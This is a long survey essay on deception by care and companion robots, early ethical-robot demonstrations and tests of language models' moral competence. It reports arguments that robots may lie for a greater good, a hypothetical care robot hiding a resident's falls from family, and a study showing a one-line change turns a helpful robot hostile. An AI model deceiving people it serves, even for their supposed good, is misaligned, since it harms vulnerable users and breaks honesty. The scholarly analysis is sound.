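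The experience machine is awkward for Sharkey and Sharkey. If the grandparents are happy and healthy and never find out, the deception has apparently harmed nobody. They could accept that conclusion, which most people would find troubling, or they could count losing touch with reality as a harm in itself, which would bring them much closer to Sparrow. They may be able to avoid this choice, because they want makers of care robots to show that their products do not infringe human rights, and someone's rights can be infringed without her noticing.

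Judging harm also requires a comparison. A resident who talks to a robot all day may be worse off than one whose daughter visits daily, but better off than one who talks to nobody. The care home partly controls which comparison applies. If it cuts its activities programme and then buys a robot, it can truthfully report that residents are less lonely than they would be without the robot.

### Deceiving for a greater good

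Isaac and Bridewell go furthest in defending robotic deception. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, they explained that "standing norms" such as "be truthful" guide ordinary conversation, while an ulterior motive is a goal that can override them. Some ulterior motives are good. If a murderer demands to know where his intended victim is, a robot that can't lie can at best stay silent, but one that can lie could send him the wrong way. Isaac blames the killings by HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on poor training in deception. HAL had orders to keep a secret from the crew, but nobody had programmed it to do so gracefully.

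To deceive well, they say, a robot must be able to represent other people's beliefs and goals, recognise ulterior motives and weigh them against standing norms. Isaac sees no reason to fear a lying robot more than a lying person, as long as some component of the robot assesses right and wrong. A robot that only seems moral does not meet this condition. The murderer example makes the robot's task look easier than it is, because it specifies that the man is a murderer. A real robot would have to work out whether the angry man at the door was a murderer or a father looking for his missing child.

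This is harder when exceptions are rare. Suppose lying is right in 1 conversation out of 100, and a robot recognises 90% of these cases but wrongly sees a reason to lie in 5% of the others. Over 10,000 conversations, it tells 90 justified lies and 495 unjustified ones, so only about 15% of its lies are justified. One justified lie might save a life, so the count alone doesn't settle whether the robot should be able to lie. But many of the unjustified lies could be serious too. For example, the care robot might tell the resident's daughter that her mother had a quiet night, to spare her worry, when her mother has fallen twice and has a bad headache.

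Bridewell replies that nobody is forced to believe a robot, because people evaluate what they hear by its source, context and content. That is a fair description of a driver using a traffic app but a poor one of a small child or a person with dementia. The daughter, who is miles away, has only the robot's report to rely on.

### Robot betrayal

Danaher thinks appeals to the greater good are too permissive when a companion robot conceals a capacity, such as its ability to film its owner. He argues that such concealment is often a betrayal, and he takes his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit.

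Margalit distinguishes thin relations from thick ones. In a thin relation, such as a purchase in a shop, the two parties owe each other little beyond the terms of the deal. Thick relations, such as friendship and family, rest on shared history, shared meaning and a sense of belonging, and the people in them owe each other loyalty. Betrayal is whatever gives someone good reason to rethink what a thick relation meant. In a typical case, such as an affair, the betrayer reassures one person about the relationship while acting with another against it.

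Danaher argues that some robots enter thick relations. Companies sell them as friends and carers, and should not escape the duties of those roles by pointing out that the product is a machine. A robot that shares moments with a person, laughs with her and helps her over many months can also create the kind of bond that Margalit describes. If the robot then secretly works against her interests, it violates a duty of loyalty, which is harder for other moral considerations to override than a contract. A driverless car or a robot barista would remain in a thin relation. Danaher also denies that a robot owes its loyalty to its manufacturer, because the manufacturer has no part in the history that robot and user share.

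Margalit suggests that only humans can have thick relations. Danaher replies that, on his ethical behaviourism, a robot that behaves enough like a friend can have them too. He finds it ironic that people who dismiss every friendship with a robot as fake can't easily explain why a spying companion is worse than a spying phone. But they can answer that a company that invites intimacy in order to exploit it can betray a person even if its robot can't. Danaher also mentions an alternative that doesn't require friendship with machines. The law could extend the duties of loyalty that lawyers owe to clients and trustees owe to beneficiaries, which now cover only a narrow range of professional dealings.

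Under Danaher's categories, a robot's maker does not seem to betray anyone by concealing the robot's weak moral judgment. A robot that pretends to have good judgment commits only superficial state deception, which Danaher usually does not count as deception. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, objects that superficial and hidden state deception can't be separated so cleanly. A robot that fakes empathy conceals its lack of empathy, and one that pretends to ponder a question conceals that it had the answer at once. He concludes that both kinds can be betrayal.

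Sætra's argument is a little too broad, since it implies that every false claim to an ability also conceals something. But people can betray a friend by hiding that they lack an ability. A woman would betray her friend if she let the friend rely on her for medical advice for years without mentioning that she had failed her medical exams. It would be a betrayal because she knew she had failed, encouraged her friend's trust anyway and put her friend at risk. By the same standard, a company betrays parents if it knows from its own tests that its robot misses household dangers but still has the robot reassure them. If nobody knew about the weakness, the company has let the parents down, perhaps badly, but it has not betrayed them.

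Lay people also seem less forgiving than Danaher. Participants in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) rated hidden state deception the most deceptive of his three kinds, but disapproved of superficial state deception too.

Danaher expects a loyal robot to deceive outsiders for its user, much as a father might cover up his son's vandalism. The care robot could therefore be loyal when it hides the resident's minor fall from her daughter. But Margalit describes loyalty as protecting a person's interests, which can conflict with what that person asks for. After the second fall, a loyal friend would probably call a doctor, even if that meant breaking a promise to the resident.

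### The comparison with actors

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan defend artificial moral agents against the charge that they deceive people by pretending to have emotions. Nobody objects when an actor pretends to grieve, and they argue that there is nothing to worry about if people know "at some level" that the robot is pretending too. They make an exception for young children, who can't tell pretence from reality, but think this calls for parental supervision or limits on children's use of such machines, not a general ban.

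The comparison works well for a robot that plays a sad character in a museum show, but less well for a companion robot in a care home. A play has a stage and an ending, while a companion robot may perform all day in the room where the resident lives. The resident may also be deceived despite knowing at some level that it is a performance, because Sætra's "partial deception" and the subconscious beliefs Sparrow describes both occur in people who know that they have a robot.

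The more serious problem is that Formosa and Ryan's reply is only about emotions. An audience can enjoy an actor playing a doctor because nobody in the theatre needs treatment. If a spectator collapses and the actor comes down in his white coat to examine him, the pretence becomes dangerous, even though the audience came to watch actors. Similarly, the girl's father may have known that the robot's warmth was an act, but he had no reason to think that its advice about scissors was one too.

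Their exception is also narrower than the reason for it, which is that some people can't distinguish pretence from reality. Some adults with dementia can't either, though Formosa and Ryan do urge caution about robots that care for vulnerable people, including the elderly. A healthy adult may also need protection if the pretence is about the robot's competence, since she can recognise it only if she knows roughly what the robot can do.

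### From false belief to harm

A false belief about a robot usually causes harm through what people do because of it. Most directly, they may hand over a decision that the robot can't make well. Sharkey and Sharkey give the example of robot teachers, which might have to judge whether a child has behaved badly or is ready to learn something. Many teachers see that robots could not replace them, but education authorities short of staff or money might not, and children would suffer from the officials' mistake. Cost could also push officials to use a robot they know is inadequate, but then deception isn't the cause.

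The deception can also cause harm by leading to a loss of human care. A resident may neglect other people because she prefers the robot, or her family may visit less because they think it meets her needs. Sharkey and Sharkey also worry about babies, and point to children in Romanian orphanages and to Harry Harlow's experiments, in which young monkeys had only wire or cloth "mothers". That evidence shows how badly infants do without adequate care, but not that a few hours a day with a robot would have a similar effect. Sharkey and Sharkey admit that the risks to children are speculative, since the experiments that could settle the matter would be unethical.

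Confiding in a robot is riskier than confiding in a teddy bear, because a connected toy can transmit what it hears. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a study in which toddlers bonded with a robot over five months at a day-care centre. They also cite Scheutz's warning that companies could exploit such bonds to sell things. Moral language probably makes the risk worse, because a child has less reason to be careful with a toy that promises never to tell than with one that merely listens.

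People may also blame the machine instead of its makers. Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people tend to treat robots as responsible even when the robots clearly are not. They reply that nobody has to blame the wrong party, and that pretending to blame a robot may be useful if it helps the robot improve. But if the girl's father concludes that this particular robot was careless, he may return it and ask for another. The company then has less reason to find out why its product can't recognise scissors in a toaster, and the next family gets a robot with the same software.

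Moral deskilling takes longer. As Formosa and Ryan recount, the philosopher Shannon Vallor fears that people who pass their moral work to machines will lose the skill to do it, much as weavers lost theirs to the power loom. She is especially concerned about care work. Formosa and Ryan call this worry important, but reply that a single machine in a laboratory deskills nobody, and that the danger arises only if such machines are common and people hand over much of their moral work. They therefore recommend that people be careful about which tasks they hand over, and how often. This answers those who would ban the machines, but not Vallor's concern about care homes.

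Deskilling doesn't require a false belief, since even an excellent robot could leave its users out of practice. But when people overrate a robot, deskilling can hide their error. The carer who defers to a robot might make 300 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, instead of the 200 she would make alone. If her own accuracy fell from 80% to 65% after some years of this, she would make 350 mistakes deciding for herself, so deferring would become the better choice. Anyone who compared her with the robot then would conclude that she was right to trust it, although she would still be making 100 more mistakes than she did before it arrived.

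Sætra argues that deception also harms society as a whole. People who have been fooled become less willing to trust, and he expects some of this distrust to spread from robots to other people. He thinks even white lies do harm. A man who always says that his partner's outfit looks good is useless as a judge of outfits, and a robot that approves of everything its owner does would be equally useless as a moral adviser. The spread of distrust to other people is a hypothesis, as Sætra acknowledges by calling for research on it. People might instead learn to distrust robots in particular, which would often benefit them.

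### Responsibility when nobody meant to deceive

Sharkey and Sharkey first argue that the robot is not responsible for the deception. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues described robots that had deceived an observer about their route, but a programmer had written the deceptive behaviour by hand. In another experiment, robots evolved misleading signals without anyone programming them directly, but people had designed the conditions and the goal. Sætra agrees and compares a robot to a costume that its designer wears at a masquerade. He does not accept unpredictability as an excuse, because somebody chose to build an unpredictable machine.

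Users share some responsibility, but often not much. People respond to robots partly involuntarily, and those most prone to this, such as small children and confused older people, are the least able to guard against it.

That leaves the people who design, sell and deploy the robot, who will often say that they never meant to deceive anyone. Andreas Matthias's idea of deception that is "foreseen but not intended" is a reply to this defence. A dentist foresees that an injection will hurt but does not intend the pain, which is a side effect of treating the tooth. She is still answerable for the pain, and must have a good enough reason to cause it and keep it as slight as she can. Likewise, the designers of a robot pet may want only to amuse a child, while knowing that the child will think it is alive. They need a good reason for accepting that result, beyond not having intended it.

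Sharkey and Sharkey also hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful deceptions that they *should* have foreseen. This negligence standard covers even a company that never considered what customers would believe. Sparrow had already argued in 2002 that it may be unethical to sell a robot if its design will foreseeably delude people. The standard has limits, since a company can't anticipate every strange belief a customer might form, but it becomes more demanding as evidence accumulates. Once a few parents have reported leaving a child alone with a talking robot because it sounded responsible, the maker can no longer call the next case unforeseeable. That excuse is weaker still if the firm advertises a toy as having "real emotions", as sellers of the small robot Cozmo did, because it should expect children to believe the claim.

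Several organisations usually contribute to the false belief. Bioethics Today's *Heartstrings and Hardware*, which discusses LOVOT companion robots in elder care, asks whether the developer, the care facility or the health workers should answer for a robot's emotional effects, or whether none of them ends up responsible. Formosa and Ryan think that rules can close such gaps in responsibility. The law can hold a dog's owner responsible for what the dog does, even though she does not fully control it, and compulsory insurance could cover injuries by driverless cars. They concede that insurance would not satisfy people who want a particular person punished. Insurance would also pay out only after the harm, whereas Sharkey and Sharkey want makers to prove beforehand that robots for sensitive uses are safe.

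One way to divide responsibility is by what each party could foresee and change. The manufacturer knows, or could find out, how often the robot fails to recognise a fall. The manager of a care home may never see those figures, but she knows which residents are confused, and she decides whether to tell families that the robot "keeps an eye on" their mother. A nurse who leaves a resident alone with the robot because the manager told her it would call for help bears little responsibility, unless she has already seen it fail to call.

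## Demonstrations: what robots built to be ethical could do

Since the mid-2000s, a few researchers have tried to build machines that make moral decisions, but most of this work stayed on paper or in simulation. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts that had given real robots even limited moral principles, one by Alan Winfield's group and one by Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson. These early robots did far less than today's chatbots, but they were simple enough that an outsider could trace each apparently moral act to the instruction that produced it.

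### A robot that predicts consequences

Winfield, Blum and Liu, in *Towards an ethical robot*, started from the idea that robots must be more than safe if people are to trust them. Their robot had to reach a goal on a floor where one area counted as a hole. Other robots, standing in for humans, sometimes headed towards the hole. The robot carried a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which the researchers called a consequence engine. Based on the outline in Robohub's *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges*, it worked in four steps:

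1. The robot generated the actions it could take next.
2. It ran each action in the simulator, along with the predicted movements of the others.
3. It evaluated how safe each outcome was.
4. It ruled out the unsafe actions, and its ordinary controller chose among the rest.

To make the robot "ethical", the researchers added a preference for actions that kept the stand-in human out of the hole, even at some risk to the robot. If the simulator predicted a fall, the robot left its route and blocked the human's path. This resembles Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, called the robot "minimally ethical" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept the description. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* similarly describes the robot as attending to one kind of moral consideration,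 the consequences of actions, but not necessarily choosing the right act overall.

In another test, two stand-in humans headed for the hole. According to Sharkey, the robot had no way of ranking them and sometimes dithered between the two. When two rescues score almost the same, a small movement by either human can change which scores higher, and a robot that keeps no record of its last choice may turn round. This is enough to explain the dithering, though an onlooker could have taken it for a moral struggle. A faster robot might have saved both humans. Formosa and Ryan cite a reply by the computer scientist Keith Miller and his colleagues, who argued that making the robot more capable would solve the problem, while making it "more ethical" would not.

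*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) then checked the design formally by running an executable model of the consequence engine through model checking, which systematically explores the states a program can reach. The model chose actions that kept humans out of harm's way whenever it could. This shows that the program follows its priorities, but people had to choose those priorities. The paper also concedes that its simple ranking of individuals and outcomes would not suit many situations in the home, especially where privacy competes with reporting. That conflict arises for the care-home resident who wants to hide a fall from her daughter.

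### A filter for lethal force

Ronald Arkin, who worked on military robots, thought that robots might one day treat people on the battlefield more humanely than soldiers do. A robot would not need to protect itself, for example, and engineers could leave out emotions that cloud a soldier's judgment.

Arkin's "ethical governor" was a filter between the software that proposed an action and the action itself. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, describes it formally. If a proposed lethal response is in the set of permissible responses, the governor lets it through. Otherwise, it replaces the response with the null response, so the robot does not fire. It also notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and warns the operator that the proposed response might have broken a constraint.

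A response had to conform to coded versions of the laws of war, and the mission's rules of engagement had to call for it. The governor also used a table of how much collateral damage was acceptable given the target's military necessity. In simulated missions, the governor limited collateral damage as intended.

But a simulated battlefield is much easier to interpret than a real one. Andreas Matthias, whose criticisms Sharkey reports, pointed to a rule from Kosovo that allowed minimum force against someone about to endanger life if nothing else could prevent it. To apply this rule, a robot would have to know what people intend. A man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing from someone else, and if the robot misjudges which, its governor will apply the rule to false information. Matthias also objected that commanders could override the governor when they judged military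 necessity to be high, so he thought "ethical advisor" would be a better name.

Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense meant to use the design. In an interview with Robohub, he said his group had developed a related governor for health care.

### Rules learned from expert cases

The Andersons derived their rules from verdicts on particular cases. Their program MedEthEx, which ran without a robot body, dealt with a single dilemma. A competent adult refuses a health worker's recommended treatment, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind. The worker has duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good, and these often conflict.

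The Andersons gave the program a set of cases in which people had already marked the ethically correct answer. It then used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a general logical rule that fits the examples. The rule it found was to challenge a refusal if

- the patient's decision is not fully autonomous, and
- accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm at all or severely violate the duty to do good.

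The Andersons regarded this as a newly discovered principle of medical ethics. Suppose a feverish woman refuses an antibiotic because she believes the nurse is poisoning her. Her decision is not fully autonomous and she will suffer harm without the drug, so the rule requires challenging her decision. But if a clear-headed woman refuses a drug that would save her life, the rule, read literally, forbids trying to change her mind, although many doctors would at least ask again.

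Someone also has to judge how autonomous a decision is before the rule can be applied. Much of the skill in such a case lies in making that judgment, which for the first woman means recognising that her fear comes from her fever.

The Andersons applied the same method to EthEl, a system that ran on a small humanoid robot called Nao. EthEl decided whether to remind a patient to take her medicine and whether to report her to an overseer if she refused, which are decisions that carers also face. The Andersons admitted that the system was limited, but thought it could be scaled up to cover more kinds of decision.

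In another attempt to have machines learn from people, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison collected stories from the public about fetching a drug from a pharmacy. They rewarded a simulated character for following the steps in those stories, and it learned to obtain the drug legitimately instead of stealing it. Sharkey called this progress "extremely limited", since it covered one scenario that the researchers had chosen. Riedl and Harrison suggested that a more general system could learn from all the stories of a culture. Developers later trained language models on enormous collections of human writing, though mainly to predict text.

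### Turning a helpful robot into a hostile one

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed how easily someone could reverse a robot's helpfulness. They used a version of the shell game in which a player, a second robot standing in for a human, had to pick which of two places was correct. The "ethical" robot had the right answer and could predict where the player was going. If the player started towards the wrong place, the robot waved its arms to point out the right one.

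The researchers then altered the robot. A competitive version got to the right place first and kept the player from reaching it. An aggressive version sent the player to the wrong place. A robot can use the same predictions to help someone or to hinder her, so the researchers concluded that building an ethical robot makes it easier to build an unethical one. The helpful and aggressive robots both gave directions, and a newcomer could tell them apart only by finding out which answer was right.

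In his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Winfield later wrote that changing less than one line of code was enough to transform the robot. He explained that a few lines held all the robot's ethical rules, so a hacker needed to reach only those lines. Any robot can be hacked, but he thought that robots with ethical rules were unusually vulnerable because altering those rules could be so dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineers could not prevent such misuse alone and that governments would have to legislate.

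### Narrow machines and a broad word

Sharkey concluded in 2017 that all the systems built by then had succeeded only in "quite narrow and specific domains". Winfield's robot could keep another robot out of a hole, but testing whether it could stop one from running out of energy would be pointless, because nobody had programmed it to do that.

She also questioned whether these were moral tasks. In her view, a situation calls for moral competence when it is ambiguous, has no single correct answer and depends on understanding the people involved. Keeping a robot out of a hole meets none of these conditions. She suggested describing Winfield's work as safety engineering, the Andersons' as patient reminders and Arkin's governor as a "military situation advisor".

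The words used to describe a robot matter because people infer from them what it can do. Sharkey quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who in 2012 called terms such as "ethical" and "humane" linguistic Trojan horses. Readers who accept such a term also accept a web of related human concepts that play no part in how the machine works. If a nurse hears that a robot is a medication reminder, she will probably keep checking for herself whether a patient seems frightened or confused. If she hears that the same robot, running the same program, is an ethical agent, she may expect it to notice these things.

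Sharkey recommended keeping robots out of roles that require moral understanding. She saw no need to build and test them first, because engineers can usually identify their limits easily from what they already know. This is true of a robot with a few lines of ethical code, but much less true of one that runs on a language model, since even its developers cannot predict from its design which household dangers it will miss. Her verdict about narrow domains is also out of date for chatbots, which will discuss moral questions on almost any subject, whether or not they answer them well.

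### Safe machines or moral machines

The best-known attack on the whole project is van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They point out that people have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features, such as sensors on lift doors, or by restricting where they may be used, as with keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. If the aim is to prevent harm, engineers should build safe robots and call them safe rather than moral.

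They also distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training so that it doesn't hurt anyone, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. The AI system Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. Robots can therefore be useful in hospitals and care homes without making moral decisions.

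They object that calling a robot "moral" is deceptive because it invites users to believe that the robot may care about them or have feelings. This could make the robot more desirable and so more profitable, but it creates a one-sided relationship based on a fiction. They want a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

The philosopher Erica Neely, a contributor to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, doubts that the word has this effect. Kant's ethics, for example, requires rationality but not feeling, so a machine could in principle be moral without caring about anyone. That is a fair point about ethical theory, but few care-home residents will have Kant's theory in mind when they read a brochure. Experiments are needed to find out whether the label misleads them. Another contributor, Alejandro Rosas, argues that a care robot that mimics feelings does not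 deceive if it genuinely follows ethical principles. Such a robot might look after a resident well, but she would still be wrong to believe that it feels something for her. The Andersons, in the same paper, think it is wrong to deliberately fool vulnerable people in this way.

On safety, Formosa and Ryan reply that van Wynsberghe and Robbins offer a false choice. They describe three kinds of case in which a safe robot is not enough, provided that handing the decision to a human would be too slow or otherwise unsuitable:

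- Doing nothing allows harm. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- The robot must weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would when there are too few doctors.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine.

The rescue case is the weakest of these. Winfield's robot rescued others by following a fixed preference, which Sharkey would call a safety feature. Winfield answers, in Poulsen and colleagues, that intention makes an act ethical. He says that someone who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole acts out of care for her, and that a robot, though it has no intentions, embodies its designers' good ones. But a lift door with a sensor does too, so this argument does not separate moral machines from safe ones.

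Conflicts between values are harder to dismiss. Fabio Fossa, another contributor, imagines a patient of sound mind who has decided to stop eating. Her robot carer keeps feeding her, without physically hurting her. The robot is working safely, yet most people would think something has gone morally wrong.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reply that robots face these conflicts only if people put the robots in charge. The law could require a human to make the decision, and a human, unlike a robot, could take responsibility for it. This works well for Fossa's patient, because a robot can stop and call a nurse. It works less well when nobody is available, as with Scheutz's patient, who wakes in severe pain while the wireless connection is down. Even then, the designers could settle some conflicts in advance, for example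 by listing harmless painkillers that the robot may give without permission. The case for building moral judgment into robots is therefore strongest where decisions are urgent and too varied to list beforehand, but the early robots provide the least evidence of success with such decisions.

Some papers take neither side. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and found seven neutral, two opposed (including Sharkey's) and only one, by Formosa and Ryan, that openly advocated such machines. A single reviewer found the papers mainly by following citations, so the counts do not show how common each view is across the field.

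### Would people trust moral machines more?

Some supporters of moral machines argue that such machines would increase public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask who or what the public is supposed to trust. To trust the algorithm, people need to be able to inspect it. Trusting the designers requires a code of conduct for them, and trusting the development process requires standards and certificates. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think it is inconsistent to argue that robots need morality because they are unpredictable and still expect people to trust them.

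Neely answers that we trust people because of what they do most of the time, even though they are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent. Formosa and Ryan think the argument from trust favours neither side. A weapon that holds fire when it detects a child is less predictable than a simple bomb, but people may trust it more because they understand the principle behind it. But a care robot that could lie to a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine would be less trustworthy, even if it lied for her own good.

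Winfield seems to have become more cautious. His group's early paper presented ethical robots as a step towards trust, but in a later paper by Poulsen and colleagues, he doubts that trust would depend on a robot's ethics and says that only field trials could show whether it does. He would rather let an older person ask her robot what it would do if she fell. If the robot behaved as she expected, she might gradually trust it. If the robot ran on a language model, though, someone would have to stage a fall to check its answer.

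More trust is a benefit only if the robot deserves it. Suppose a carer defers to a robot because its maker calls it a moral companion, but would have decided for herself if it had been sold as a medication reminder. If she is the better judge, the label leads her to make more mistakes. Supporters of the trust argument therefore first have to show that the robots are good enough to deserve that trust.

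### The objection from practical wisdom

Some philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition think that no machine could deserve the label. Sison and Redín argue roughly as follows.

1. Moral agents are beings that perform voluntary actions.
2. A voluntary action originates in the agent, who knows what she is doing and why.
3. A machine's goal comes from an algorithm that people designed, and the machine can choose only the means to that goal.
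4. Machines therefore do not act voluntarily and are not moral agents.

They add that moral goodness concerns a whole person, whereas a machine is good at particular tasks. Aristotle distinguished production, which people judge by skill, from action, which they judge by the person's virtue, especially practical wisdom. On this view, a care robot is an instrument of production, however considerate it sounds.

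The third step is weaker for language models than for Winfield's robot, because a language model's aims emerge from training rather than being written out as a list of instructions. Sison and Redín could reply that training also comes from outside, but so does a child's upbringing, which Aristotle thought essential to good character. They would need to explain why upbringing can give a person aims of her own while training cannot do the same for a machine. A plausible answer is that people can reflect on their aims and reject them, but that leaves open whether a machine could ever do so too.

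Constantinescu and Crisp (2022), in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, say that virtue requires performing the right actions, with the right feelings and in the right way. They argue that AI systems meet none of these requirements and can at most behave as if they were virtuous. The requirement of right feelings is the most disputed. Formosa and Ryan suggest that feelings may help humans decide well without being necessary for good decisions in general, and they cite Arkin's work on coding a substitute for guilt into robots. Sison and Redín find it hard to see how guilt could work in an agent that doesn't feel it.

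Even if a robot can't be virtuous, it might still do the right thing. A father who leaves his daughter with a robot needs it to keep her away from the toaster, and a robot without feelings or voluntary actions might do this well. The Aristotelian objection matters to him mainly because of what it implies about how well the robot will perform. Practical wisdom includes noticing which facts matter, and in the early demonstrations people had done most of this beforehand by marking the hole, listing the duties and writing the rules of engagement. The robots' success is therefore weak evidence that a robot could cope in a kitchen, where nobody has marked the dangers.

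### How developers now describe their models

Sharkey hoped that people writing about robots would limit their use of words such as "moral" and "caring". Leading AI developers have since used such words freely to describe language models, which run chatbots and can run talking robots.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI, October 2026). Under the Spec, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Aristotle gave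 much the same reason for thinking that general rules are not enough.

Anthropic (January 2026) writes in *Claude's Constitution* that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment in its model Claude to imposing strict rules. It hopes Claude will have the practical wisdom to apply those values in real situations. Anthropic also defends its use of words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", because it expects Claude, which learned from human writing, to draw on human concepts in its reasoning, and because it thinks some humanlike qualities may be desirable.

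The Trojan horse complaint only partly applies to language models. In Winfield's robot, the word "ethical" referred only to a few preferences about holes, whereas a language model has learned a great deal about how people use moral words and can apply them to new cases. Noel Sharkey's claim that human concepts are no part of how the machine works is therefore harder to defend for these models. But his worry about readers remains, because someone who reads that a model has "care" among its values may conclude that it cares about her.

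Anthropic does not assume it has succeeded. Its constitution currently gives human oversight priority over Claude's broader ethical judgment, partly because flawed training could leave Claude with mistaken values without anyone noticing. In their documents, both companies describe what they want their models to be like. A manufacturer that advertised a care robot as having practical wisdom because it ran on one of these models would be presenting the developer's aim as the robot's ability.

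## Tests: how well language models handle moral questions

Developers can describe the values they hope a model has, but tests are needed to find out how it handles moral questions. Most tests give a language model written problems. A few let the model act in a simulated job, and a handful concern robots. The results conflict, partly because researchers disagree about what a good answer proves.

### Performance and competence

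Haas and colleagues (2026), a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it produces them in response to the considerations that make them appropriate.

Suppose two models have each made the right decision in 100 cases about who should get an organ transplant. One responds to how ill the patients are, and the other to the length of their medical files, which are usually longer for sicker patients. They perform identically until a very ill patient has a short file. Nobody can check every such case in advance. Haas and colleagues therefore regard competence, which here means responding to illness rather than file length, as probably the best evidence that a model will perform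 reliably at scale, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service that interviewed one of them, the philosopher Joshua May. An ethical behaviourist could accept this, since the two models eventually behave differently.

Moral competence is hard to test for three reasons, one of which is that imitated moral reasoning can look just like the real thing. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Language models have learned from the standard test questions and from what people have written about those questions, so a sensible answer to a well-known dilemma may only repeat other people's answers. May and his co-authors therefore want new questions, designed to expose a model that guesses what the questioner hopes to hear.

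Another difficulty, moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations bear on a case and affect one another. May's example is lying to a spouse, which people usually disapprove of, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A good test varies both kinds of detail and checks that only the morally relevant ones change the model's answer.

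The remaining difficulty, pluralism, is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and may have no stable one of its own. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, consider this the most serious of the three difficulties. People also differ, both between cultures and within them. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models' judgments of real dilemmas with people's. The models matched human judgments where people mostly agreed, but where people were divided, they missed much of the range of opinion and relied on fewer values. The staff of a care home might well disagree about whether a robot should tell a daughter about her mother's fall, and a resident who heard only the robot's answer would not know about the disagreement.

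May does not think that current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

### Noticing what matters

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, complain that tests mostly check whether a model's verdicts match people's. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, instead examined five skills: noticing the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, explaining why each matters, reaching an overall judgment, and recognising what further information would help. They suspected that most tests make it too easy to notice what matters by leaving out irrelevant details and using words such as "steal" that reveal what is at stake.

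In the first experiment, six models and members of the public answered questions about 12 published cases. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of five skills. No model did significantly worse than the public on any skill. GPT-4o, the strongest model, did significantly better than the public on four skills, and four models did better at spotting missing information.

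The second experiment used 12 new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at noticing the relevant features, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash still beat the public at spotting missing information.

The reversal is modest. Claude's log-odds score for noticing what mattered was 0.14 in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second, which means that judges would prefer its answers to the human ones about 53% of the time in the first and 41% in the second. The public also had some advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which may mean that their training adds little in everyday cases, or that untrained judges don't notice what it adds.

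Seth Lazar, who worked on this study, now thinks it was too small. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he describes a follow-up with 1,000 cases, to which his group added irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat transcript or deliberate distractions. Capable models picked out largely the same moral features with and without these additions, while a very small model did badly. This suggests that extra text no longer confuses strong models much. But the test compares each model with itself, so a model that overlooked the resident's headache both times would pass. Lazar also says the test may be too easy to distinguish good models from very good ones.

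### Reasoning about a case

*MOREBENCH* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) was designed to evaluate how models reason as well as what they conclude. Philosophers wrote a detailed rubric for each of 1,000 dilemmas, and an automated judge checked which of its criteria a model's analysis met. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from Lazar's MINT Lab, reports that models averaged 77.5% on criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% on criteria about logical reasoning. The overview concludes that models have learned to give inoffensive answers without the reasoning that would support them.

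In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think such conclusions overstate the failure. Nobody had asked people to write the same analyses, so a score of 60% might be better or worse than a person's. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. On 100 of the dilemmas, the rubrics of three leading models included 83.6% to 89.0% of the considerations in the philosophers' rubrics, although the same models' analyses scored only about 70%. They also judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. Rewriting these criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

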